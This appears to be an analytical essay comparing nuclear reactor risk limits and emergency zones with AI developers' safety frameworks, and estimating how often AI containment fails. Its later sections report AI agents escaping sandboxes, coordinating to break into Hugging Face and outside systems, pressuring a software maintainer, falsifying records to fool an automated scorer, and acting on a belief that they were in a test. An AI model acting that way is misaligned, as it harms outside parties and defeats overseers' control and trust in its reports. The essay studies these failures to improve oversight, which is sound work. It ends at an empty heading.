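Suppose a small reactor has a fence a quarter of a mile away and only two accidents that damage its core. In the first, the containment holds and the dose at the fence is 0.2 rem. In the second, a bypass, it is 64 rem. As a rough rule, assume the dose falls with distance like this:

dose = dose at the fence × (distance to the fence / distance)^1.5

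At 4 miles, 16 times as far as the fence, the dose from the bypass is 64 rem divided by 16^1.5, or 1 rem. A zone that covers the bypass therefore has a radius of 4 miles. Without the bypass, the zone ends at the fence, because the other accident gives no one outside the fence as much as 1 rem.

The accident with an intact containment happens 2 times in a million years, and the bypass 0.2 times. The designer then improves prevention, which cuts both frequencies by a factor of four, to 0.5 and 0.05. The table shows the zone's radius before and after the improvement, under three ways of accounting for likelihood.

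| | Original reactor | Better prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Largest dose from either accident | 4 miles | 4 miles |
| Average dose, weighted by frequency | 0.8 miles | 0.8 miles |
| Largest dose, leaving out accidents rarer than 0.1 per million years | 4 miles | At the fence |

The averaging method depends only on the relative likelihood of the two accidents, so making both four times rarer doesn't change its result. A cutoff depends on absolute frequency, so it excludes the bypass from the calculation after the improvement, even though the bypass would harm as many people as before. The reactor's CCFP stays at about 0.09, so it meets the one-in-ten guideline in every case.

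If the bypass were slightly more than twice as frequent as estimated, its frequency would be above the cutoff and the zone would have to be 4 miles again. As with Design B's core damage frequency, no operating record is long enough to show whether the estimate is that far off.

### Clinch River and NuScale

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) received the first approval of this kind before the rule existed. In 2016 it applied for an early site permit for small reactors at Clinch River in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. TVA hadn't chosen a design, so it submitted two emergency plans and a method for sizing the zone. One plan was for a zone that ended at the site boundary, and the other was for a radius of about 2 miles. TVA used NuScale's small water-cooled reactor as an example of a design that could qualify for the smaller zone. The NRC issued the permit in December 2019, with exemptions from the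 10-mile requirement. A later applicant would still have to show that the chosen reactor met the criteria.

NuScale obtained approval for its own sizing method in October 2022. The method uses the plant's PRA to select accident sequences and then calculates their doses. NuScale advertised that the zone could end at the site boundary, but each plant's owner has to justify that for its particular site. NuScale's first customer, a group of utilities planning a plant in Idaho, canceled the project in November 2023.

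The NRC had accepted smaller zones before. It cites three reactors with 5-mile zones: Fort St. Vrain (842 megawatts of heat), Big Rock Point in Michigan (240), and La Crosse in Wisconsin (165). A module of NuScale's first certified design would produce about 160 megawatts of heat, almost the same as La Crosse, so size alone can't explain the change from 5 miles to the fence. The change has to come from a better containment, slower accidents, more realistic release estimates, or a different choice of which accidents to include.

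In May 2025 TVA applied to build a BWRX-300 at Clinch River. That reactor would produce roughly 870 megawatts of heat, which is under the rule's limit. That month the NRC also approved a larger NuScale design with six modules of 250 megawatts each.

Frequency estimates matter more under the newest rules. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, writes that PRA is central to emergency planning under Part 53, whereas in the older licensing rules it mostly supplements other analysis. According to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*, exemptions from emergency planning requirements have normally needed no environmental assessment since April 2026, although the safety requirements haven't changed. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reports that the NRC proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing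 in July 2026 that covers emergency preparedness and siting.

### Smaller releases or rarer ones

Supporters of smaller zones have a good argument based on reactor size, which doesn't depend on accident frequency. A reactor that produces 250 megawatts of heat contains about a twelfth as much short-lived radioactive material as one that produces 3,000. If it released the same share of that material, the rough rule above would shrink a 10-mile distance to about 2 miles. Experiments and mechanistic source terms are needed to determine whether it would release the same share.

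This advantage depends on the modules failing one at a time. If a single earthquake damaged all six modules of the larger NuScale plant, which share a building and a pool of water, the same rule would give a distance of about 6 miles. The NRC's size limit applies to each module, so it doesn't limit their combined size. Analysts can study how likely such an accident is, but Fukushima Daiichi showed that they can be badly wrong when they treat neighboring reactors as independent.

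If a release can't begin for a day or more after an accident starts, local officials may be able to organize an evacuation as they go along. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which evaluates off-site plans, objected that general disaster planning was no substitute for plans and exercises designed for a radiological accident. The Fukushima accident gives some support to FEMA's view. Japanese authorities had planned for a zone of 8 to 10 kilometers but evacuated people out to 20 kilometers, and dozens of hospital patients and nursing home residents died during or soon after the move. Those deaths are also a reason not to evacuate people unnecessarily, but a plan can include instructions to stay indoors.

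The NRC estimated that the 2023 rule would save the industry and the agency a combined $8 million to $15 million or so, less than it estimated a single filtered vent at a Mark I reactor would cost. Developers would probably benefit more from being able to build closer to towns and factories, which might buy heat as well as electricity.

The cost argument is much stronger if one accepts the calculated frequencies. Suppose off-site planning for the example reactor cost $1 million a year. With a bypass frequency of 0.05 per million years, planning would cost $20 trillion for each accident in which it was needed. At 4 per million years, the average LERF for operating US plants, it would still cost $250 billion. By this reasoning, many existing 10-mile zones might not be worth their cost either, and anyone who wants to keep them has to defend planning on other grounds, as the task force did in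 1978.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists and Jeff Baran, a commissioner until 2023, both opposed shrinking zones to the site boundary. Baran dissented from the Clinch River exemptions and objected to the draft rule, but his term ended before the final vote. Opponents argue that emergency plans exist in case the designer's claims about prevention are wrong, so those claims can't justify removing the plans. The argument from unmodeled causes is especially strong here, because a frequency cutoff excludes the accidents whose frequencies analysts know least about.

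Supporters can reply that planning has to stop somewhere. The task force left the response to some doses beyond 10 miles to be improvised, and nobody prepares for every conceivable disaster. More data could narrow the uncertainty in an accident's frequency, but no experiment can determine whether the cutoff should be 1 in 10 million per year or 1 in a billion, or whether there should be one at all. An experiment also can't settle Thompson's question about giving up safety in one layer because of improvements in another. These are policy choices, and the NRC made part of the choice when it listed likelihood among the factors without giving a numerical cutoff.

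A compromise would be to apply the full 1-rem test only to the more likely accidents and keep some cheaper preparations for the rest, such as a phone warning system and a list of people who would need help to leave. The Nuclear Energy Institute suggested something similar in the 1990s, with a small "response area" near the plant inside a larger "awareness area". Local authorities could expand the cheaper preparations if the frequency estimate turned out to be wrong. The mistake would be harder to correct if a town had meanwhile grown up to the plant's fence, which is a reason to decide on siting and emergency planning together.

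The NRC hasn't extended the new approach to large water-cooled reactors because, it said, these reactors already had an established framework and their owners had shown no clear interest in changing it. An AP1000 therefore keeps its 10-mile zone despite its very low calculated core damage frequency. If a low frequency were enough to justify a smaller zone, the AP1000's owner could request one, just as the owner of a small reactor can.

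## Do AI developers set separate limits for incidents and for their escalation?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a policy for avoiding AI catastrophes, but none sets a limit on how often incidents may happen or how likely they may be to escalate. Instead, the companies name capabilities that would make a system dangerous and call for safeguards once a system has them. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers works in much the same way.

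### The counterparts of core damage and containment

The identity that connects core damage to large releases has a simple counterpart for AI:

frequency of catastrophe = frequency of AI incidents × probability that an incident escapes containment and escalates

An AI incident is an event in which a system takes a harmful or unauthorized action, or someone misuses it. AI containment is the set of safeguards, such as isolation, access limits, monitoring and shutdown, that stop an incident from causing wider harm. Multiplying the rate of incidents by the probability that an incident escalates gives the rate of catastrophes only if every catastrophe begins with a counted incident and "escalates" means becoming a catastrophe.

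In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), treats misuse and loss of control as separate risks. He argues that misuse depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back if something looks wrong. The counterparts of core damage and containment differ between the two risks.

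| | Misuse by people | Unauthorized action by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | A user gets dangerous help, such as instructions for making a pathogen | The system breaks into a computer that nobody told it to touch |
| Prevention | Training the system to refuse, and filters that block dangerous answers | Training that doesn't reward cheating or deception |
| Containment | Detecting the misuse and stopping the user before any harm | Isolated computers, monitoring and a way to stop the system |
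| Bypass | A thief copies the model and runs it without the developer's safeguards | The system gets out by a route the developer left open |

The event in the last entry has already happened on a small scale. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, in September 2026 an OpenAI model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited internet access.

Containment is especially weak against misuse. A developer can close a user's account, but it can't take back instructions that the user has already copied. Most of its safeguards therefore have to work before the user receives the answer. After that, preventing harm depends largely on others, such as laboratories that screen orders for dangerous DNA.

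The boundary between an incident and its containment is also easy to move. Suppose people ask a system for dangerous help 1,000 times a year, the filters miss 1 request in 100, and 1 in 10,000 of the resulting answers leads to a catastrophe. Catastrophes then occur once every 1,000 years on average. If every request counts as an incident, the filters are part of containment and the probability of escalation is 1 in a million. That probability rises to 1 in 10,000 if only answered requests count, because the filters are then part of prevention. The same problem arose with fuel particles that fail one at a time, where the CCFP depended on the choice of threshold.

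Developers also couldn't simply adopt the figure of one in ten, which makes sense for reactors because core damage is already very rare. With ten incidents a year, a one-in-ten chance of escalation would mean about one catastrophe a year.

### Capabilities paired with safeguards

A capability threshold describes what a system could do, not how often it will do it. Capability is more like the amount of radioactive material in a reactor core than the core damage frequency (CDF). A policy based on such thresholds resembles a rule that every reactor above a certain size must have a containment.

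A rule like that has one clear advantage over a limit on catastrophes alone. Design B's owner couldn't justify leaving out the containment by claiming that the core would almost never be damaged, and a developer couldn't justify leaving out safeguards by claiming that a dangerous system would almost never misbehave. But the rule has to specify how strong the safeguards must be. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient. The companies mostly describe what counts as sufficient in words rather than numbers.

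### Anthropic

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version paired capability levels with required safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

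Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, lists what Anthropic plans to do on its own alongside what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic can't promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally, but it has said it will delay development if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead.

Under the recommendations, developers should make a "strong argument" at each capability threshold. Once a system could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This standard limits the final outcome, so it's closer to LRF than to CDF or CCFP, but it uses the word "significantly" instead of a number.

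For systems that might sabotage their developer's work, the argument can draw on both prevention, such as evidence that a model has no tendency to deceive people, and containment, such as code review, restricted access and monitoring. Anthropic sets no minimum for either and expects that an early case may rely heavily on the model's limited capabilities. A developer very confident in one part of the argument could therefore neglect another, which is the imbalance the NRC's guideline was meant to prevent.

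The numbers in the policy measure capability. For example, one test for automated research is whether AI has doubled the rate of AI progress.

Anthropic comes closest to separating the two factors in its assessments. Anthropic (2026) announced that its new Risk Reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the main claims in the *Risk Report* (2026) published in August are in words. The report describes severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't detected as "very unlikely" in its models, and catastrophic harm from undetected pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

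The first claim is about prevention and the second is about containment, but nobody can multiply them reliably. If they mean a 1 percent chance of such misalignment and a 70 percent chance of mitigating its harm, the chance that the misalignment exists and its harm goes unmitigated is 0.3 percent, assuming a misaligned model would certainly attempt that harm. If they mean 10 percent and 60 percent, the chance is 4 percent, more than ten times as high. In both cases, the chance that containment fails is well above one in ten, so most of the protection comes from prevention. Both claims are also Anthropic's estimates, and the policy doesn't limit how high they may go.

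### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm, including help with biological and chemical weapons. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. A system with a High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity.

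OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no number for how unlikely that harm must be. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented as a stronger requirement than before. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework.

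OpenAI has numerical targets for responding to incidents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within the next 30 minutes that the alert is false. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

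Like the NRC's 24-hour goal, these figures set a performance standard for containment, but they aren't estimates of how often it will fail. Unlike the radioactive material in a reactor's containment, though, an AI system doesn't become less dangerous while people investigate an alert. Whether an hour is short enough depends on what the system can do in that time, which may change with each new model.

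### Google and the European code

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, also identifies capability levels that call for additional safeguards. The April 2026 revision raised the security standard for misuse to what Google calls Security Level 2+. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as Level 2 on a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The scale grades security by the attackers it should stop.

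A security level is another deterministic standard for containment, but it is defined by the attackers that the safeguards must withstand instead of by specified accidents. It mainly addresses theft of the model, which is the AI counterpart of containment bypass. Frontier Risk also criticized Google's framework for relying on the company's internal judgment, with limited outside accountability.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further by requiring companies that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, though they may do so in words. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They also have to define risk tiers, at least in terms of capabilities, and decide in advance which risks they will accept. Numerical risk estimates are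 optional in these criteria. The code requires signatories to report serious incidents but doesn't limit how many they may have.

Signatories can treat deployed and internal systems differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules, applies its process to models released to the public. It covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

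| | Limit on incidents | Limit on escalation | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | None | None; one argument may cover both | Only for capability |
| OpenAI's framework | None | None; safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk | Only for the size of the harm |
| Google's framework | None | Security levels against theft | None for risk |
| EU code | None | None; companies set their own criteria | Optional |

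OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared numerical capability thresholds, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Even a perfect measure, like a reactor's power rating, could determine which systems need containment but not how reliable the containment has to be.

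### Safety cases for training

OpenAI separated prevention from mitigation more clearly on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, two months after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. It proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context".

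The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines' three technical parts:

- Alignment training, the first line of defense, should make harmful behavior less likely. Developers would remove tasks that reward cheating and penalize models that exploit flaws in their tests.
- Containment should stop a misbehaving model from getting out. Developers would have their own models attack the isolated environments, called sandboxes, and fix any gaps.
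- Monitoring should detect harmful actions quickly, alert someone, and pause the run before harm results.

In nuclear terms, alignment training is prevention and the other two are mitigation. A reviewer could reject a run with weak containment even if its alignment training looked excellent. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the run. But OpenAI sets no probability target for any part. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment.

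OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains why deployment needs a different balance from training. During training, OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, so it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring, and cuts the model off from the live internet. A deployed model needs wider access to be useful, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. In effect, a model starts out like Design A and moves toward Design B. Any limit on escalation would have to account for this shift, because a target that is easy to meet in a sealed research cluster may be impossible to meet for a model working on a customer's computer.

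According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending model has the same flaw as the model it monitors, that flaw could cause both prevention and containment to fail.

### Proposals closer to the nuclear model

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, recommended that companies define risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, and use them to help set capability thresholds. For now, they advised basing most decisions on capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk. Companies could rely on risk thresholds more directly once their risk estimates improve.

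*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. The developer first decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then sets each pair so that whenever the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator has to reach a level that keeps the total risk tolerable.

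This resembles limits on CDF and CCFP, but the required containment depends on the danger instead of being fixed. Suppose the developer tolerates one catastrophe per 10,000 years. If it expects ten incidents a year from a model with a given score, at most 1 incident in 100,000 may escalate, but if it expects one incident per century, 1 in 100 may. This avoids the NRC's problem of safer designs facing a tighter release limit. But if the developer expects fewer than one incident in 10,000 years, the formula requires no containment, so it would still need a separate minimum to rule out Design B. The developer would also have to know how many incidents to expect at a given score.

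Other researchers have tried to supply that link. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) adapts nuclear and aerospace methods to trace paths from a system's features to harm in society, and gives each path a band of likelihood and severity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray et al., 2025) divides the risk from cyberattacks into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed, and the damage they do. The first two factors give the frequency of attempts, and the third is partly a measure of the defenses. The numbers depend heavily on expert judgment, but the models can still show which assumption matters most.

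### Should developers set numbers now?

Outsiders have little to check when a developer judges risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. Under its current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. If a developer published a numerical limit, critics could object that an estimate was above it, or that the developer had changed the limit to fit the model. The developer would also have to write down its assumptions to set the limit, even if the result was imprecise.

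Separate limits for incidents and for their escalation would also prevent developers from neglecting one layer because they are confident in another. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. A minimum standard for each layer would have required other safeguards as well before the attack.

The main argument against numerical limits is that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well. When OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behavior in September 2026, it warned that they weren't evidence of how often such behavior occurs, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. A new model may also behave differently from the last, so a good record doesn't carry over the way decades of experience with similar pumps does. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may increasingly be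 able to detect and manipulate tests, a source of error that reactor engineers never had to consider.

A limit on incidents could also penalize developers for monitoring more closely. A developer that doubled its monitoring would probably find more incidents and might exceed the limit, while one that hardly looked would comply. A core melt is hard to overlook or redefine, but a developer can more easily decide that an unauthorized action was too minor to count. Chairman Meserve worried that owners would adjust their models until a plant complied. That worry applies more strongly to AI developers, because they do most of their own assessment.

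These objections are strong reasons not to make a number binding now, but weaker reasons not to publish one. The NRC's commissioners also thought PRA was too uncertain for licensing standards, and they still found a core damage benchmark useful. But by then they had 15 years of experience with reactor PRAs, which AI developers don't have. It might be better to start with a limit on escalation, because a developer can deliberately attack its own containment and count the failures. Whether it met a limit on incidents would depend mostly on how hard it looked for them.

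## Can the probability that AI containment fails be estimated?

A developer that attacks its own containment 29 times without breaching it can claim, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in ten such attacks would succeed. To claim fewer than one in a hundred, it needs 299 attacks without a breach. Both claims assume that the attacks are independent and representative of the incidents that will occur in use. The incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed in 2026 suggest that AI tests rarely meet either condition.

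If containment fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1 and n = 29, that is just under 5 percent, so containment that failed one time in ten would rarely get through 29 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the required number of trials from 29 to 46 for p = 0.1, and from 299 to 473 for p = 0.01.

Developers can test containment by staging as many attacks as they like, but a run in which the system sticks to its task does not test it, just as a year of normal operation does not test a reactor's containment building. Even a million uneventful runs may therefore include no tests of containment.

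Repeating a trial also adds little if the outcome depends on something that stays the same. Suppose 1 sandbox in 20 has a hidden flaw that always lets the system out, and the other 19 never fail. A sandbox picked at random then has a failure probability of 0.05. But a tester who runs 300 attacks in one sandbox has a 95 percent chance of seeing no failures, because the 300 attacks amount to one trial. To get 29 trials, the tester would need 29 separately built sandboxes.

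### A barrier that agents broke through

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, copies that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company ran the tests in sandboxes and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code in 41 worker processes on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

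The incident began when agents went looking for ways around their assigned tasks. The containment had several opportunities to stop them:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a test and advised that they didn't need to stop it.
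- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They took it offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. The alert that led OpenAI to shut down the tests came on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. The isolation failed more than once, but people or monitoring tools detected trouble three times before the breach. The response to those warnings was at least as weak as the sandbox, and a record that listed only "containment failed" would not show this.

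It is also unclear how many failures to count. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in. Their behavior clearly depended on what the others were doing.

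Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If the outcomes of n agents all have a correlation of r with one another, the agents are worth about this many independent trials:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,200 agents are equivalent to about 10 independent trials. The correlation on the message board was probably much higher, so the attack is closer to a single independent trial than to 700.

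Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. They spent six days at OpenAI, but the agreed scope of their work did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The independent evidence is therefore mostly about the incident, and the account of the containment comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI also tried to estimate how much the test conditions had mattered. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround its released products could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. This is an estimate of prevention, and it doesn't measure how often containment would hold in the remaining cases. Those cases might be the hardest to contain, so dividing the test result by 100 wouldn't give a reliable rate for deployment.

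### A barrier left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six runs, which Anthropic grouped into three incidents, Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the test environment had left the connection open. The closest nuclear counterpart is a failure to isolate the containment.

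In each case, the incident was the break-in, and most of the containment was missing. The runs weren't isolated, nobody monitored them as they happened, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. Other things limited the harm. In one run, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, but the site hosting it removed it after about an hour. In another, the model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

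Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000, but this is not a containment failure rate, because Claude presumably never attacked anything outside the test in most of the runs. Counting only the six runs gives a failure rate of 100 percent, but this is not a good estimate either, because Anthropic was looking for runs in which Claude had gained access, so the count would leave out any run in which it attacked a real system and failed.

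In September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, found no more incidents. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, roughly 2,500 times lower than the first figure. The rate fell almost entirely because the wider search included transcripts in which such an incident was much less likely.

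The four incidents may also share a cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner built all four tests. The incidents are good evidence that this arrangement was unsafe, but weak evidence about how often another supplier's sandbox would fail.

### No barrier to the internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, gave its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models, again with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

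Ten of the 122 runs, about 8 percent, had an incident. That share corresponds to the frequency of core damage, not to the probability of containment failure, so it is not comparable to the NRC's one in ten, even though the two numbers are close. It also varied widely between models. Incidents occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, 1 of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The runs were not independent either, since most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

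AISI's sandbox kept the agents away from its internal systems, but no agent tried to break out, so that barrier was not tested. On the internet side, AISI relied on general security monitoring and, in effect, on the caution of people outside AISI. It has found no real-world harm. If the 10 runs are treated as independent trials of those defenses, 10 successes support only the claim that fewer than 26 percent of such incidents would cause harm. If they amount to only two independent trials, the figure is 78 percent. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases.

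### From tests to ordinary use

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic left its connection open by mistake, while AISI did so deliberately. But in all these tests, the testers had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, so prevention was weakest just when containment most needed to hold. An incident rate from such a test will usually overestimate the rate in ordinary use.

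Impossible tasks probably raised it further. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, errors in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, because agents sometimes acted the same way when their instructions were correct.

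METR (2026) calls a system's ability to detect that it is in a test "evaluation awareness". If a system behaves better when it detects a test, the results will understate the risk. But a system that wrongly believes it is in a test can behave worse. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the malicious software would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation and carried on. Because the error can go in either direction, a developer can't correct for it just by adding a safety margin.

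Evidence from ordinary use avoids this problem, but a record without major incidents may just mean that nobody has searched the right files. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low. It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents. Five months later, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had broken into someone else's system in January. The break-in had gone unnoticed for months, though it happened in a test, so METR's statement about public use may still be correct.

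Containment records also go out of date as developers replace their models. Suppose a developer replaces its model every four months, and the containment faces one serious incident a month. Each model then provides four trials, and even if containment succeeds in all four, the developer can claim only that the failure probability is below 53 percent. The developer could add the results from older models, but they may not be comparable. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models in Anthropic's first disclosure, recognized that the target was real in all four of its runs and continued, while the newest model stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that it would need more tests to be confident.

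### Accidents that look for a way out

Unlike molten fuel, which moves under gravity and pressure, an AI agent can try one route after another, so the ability that makes an incident possible may also help the agent get past the containment. OpenAI had trained the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack to be highly persistent. Its agents were also more likely to end up on the message board the longer they could work on a task. A failure probability estimated from trials with a weaker or less persistent model will therefore tend to be too low for its successor.

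A reactor accident also doesn't tamper with the instruments. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of about 1,300 agent transcripts contained small entries that the agents had falsified, apparently as tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The disagreement matters for any estimate because a count of failures based on falsified records may be wrong.

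### Do the safeguards fail together?

The 2026 incidents are also the best public evidence on whether AI safeguards fail independently, and they suggest that safeguards may not. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes relied on the same internal service, so a flaw in that service weakened all of them. Anthropic's four incidents all involved the same partner. OpenAI concluded in its report that every security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls across prevention, detection and mitigation. It is adding a second layer of network isolation, separate from the one at the sandbox.

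Analysis after an incident can have a shared weakness too. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to sort it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged this and called such AI agents "often-unreliable". A model that tends to miss a certain kind of misbehavior in its own work may well miss it in the transcripts of its copies.

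None of this gives a figure for the correlation between safeguards, which a developer could measure only by testing them together. Suppose a system has three safeguards, and each passes 29 trials on its own without a failure, which puts an upper limit of 0.1 on its failure probability. The developer can't multiply the three limits to claim that all three would fail together in fewer than 1 in 1,000 incidents. That would assume the safeguards fail independently, which none of the 87 trials tested. To support the claim directly, the developer would need 2,995 trials of the whole system without a failure.

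### When fewer incidents look worse

Like CCFP, a ratio of escapes to incidents has the defect that it can rise when a designer prevents the milder accidents. Suppose a developer records 1,000 incidents a year. In 900 of them, the careless ones, a system oversteps its task but makes little effort to get out. The other 100 are persistent. If the containment fails in 1 percent of the careless incidents and 20 percent of the persistent ones, there are 29 escapes, or 2.9 percent of all incidents.

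Better training then eliminates 90 percent of the careless incidents but none of the persistent ones. Escapes fall to about 21 a year, but there are now only 190 incidents, so the share of incidents that end in escape rises to 11 percent. A developer that had met a 10 percent limit on this share would now exceed it because it made its system safer.

The developer could also lower the rate without changing the system, by starting to record trivial incidents that the containment had always stopped. Recording another 1,000 of these would reduce the original 2.9 percent to about 1.5 percent.

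### What developers could measure now

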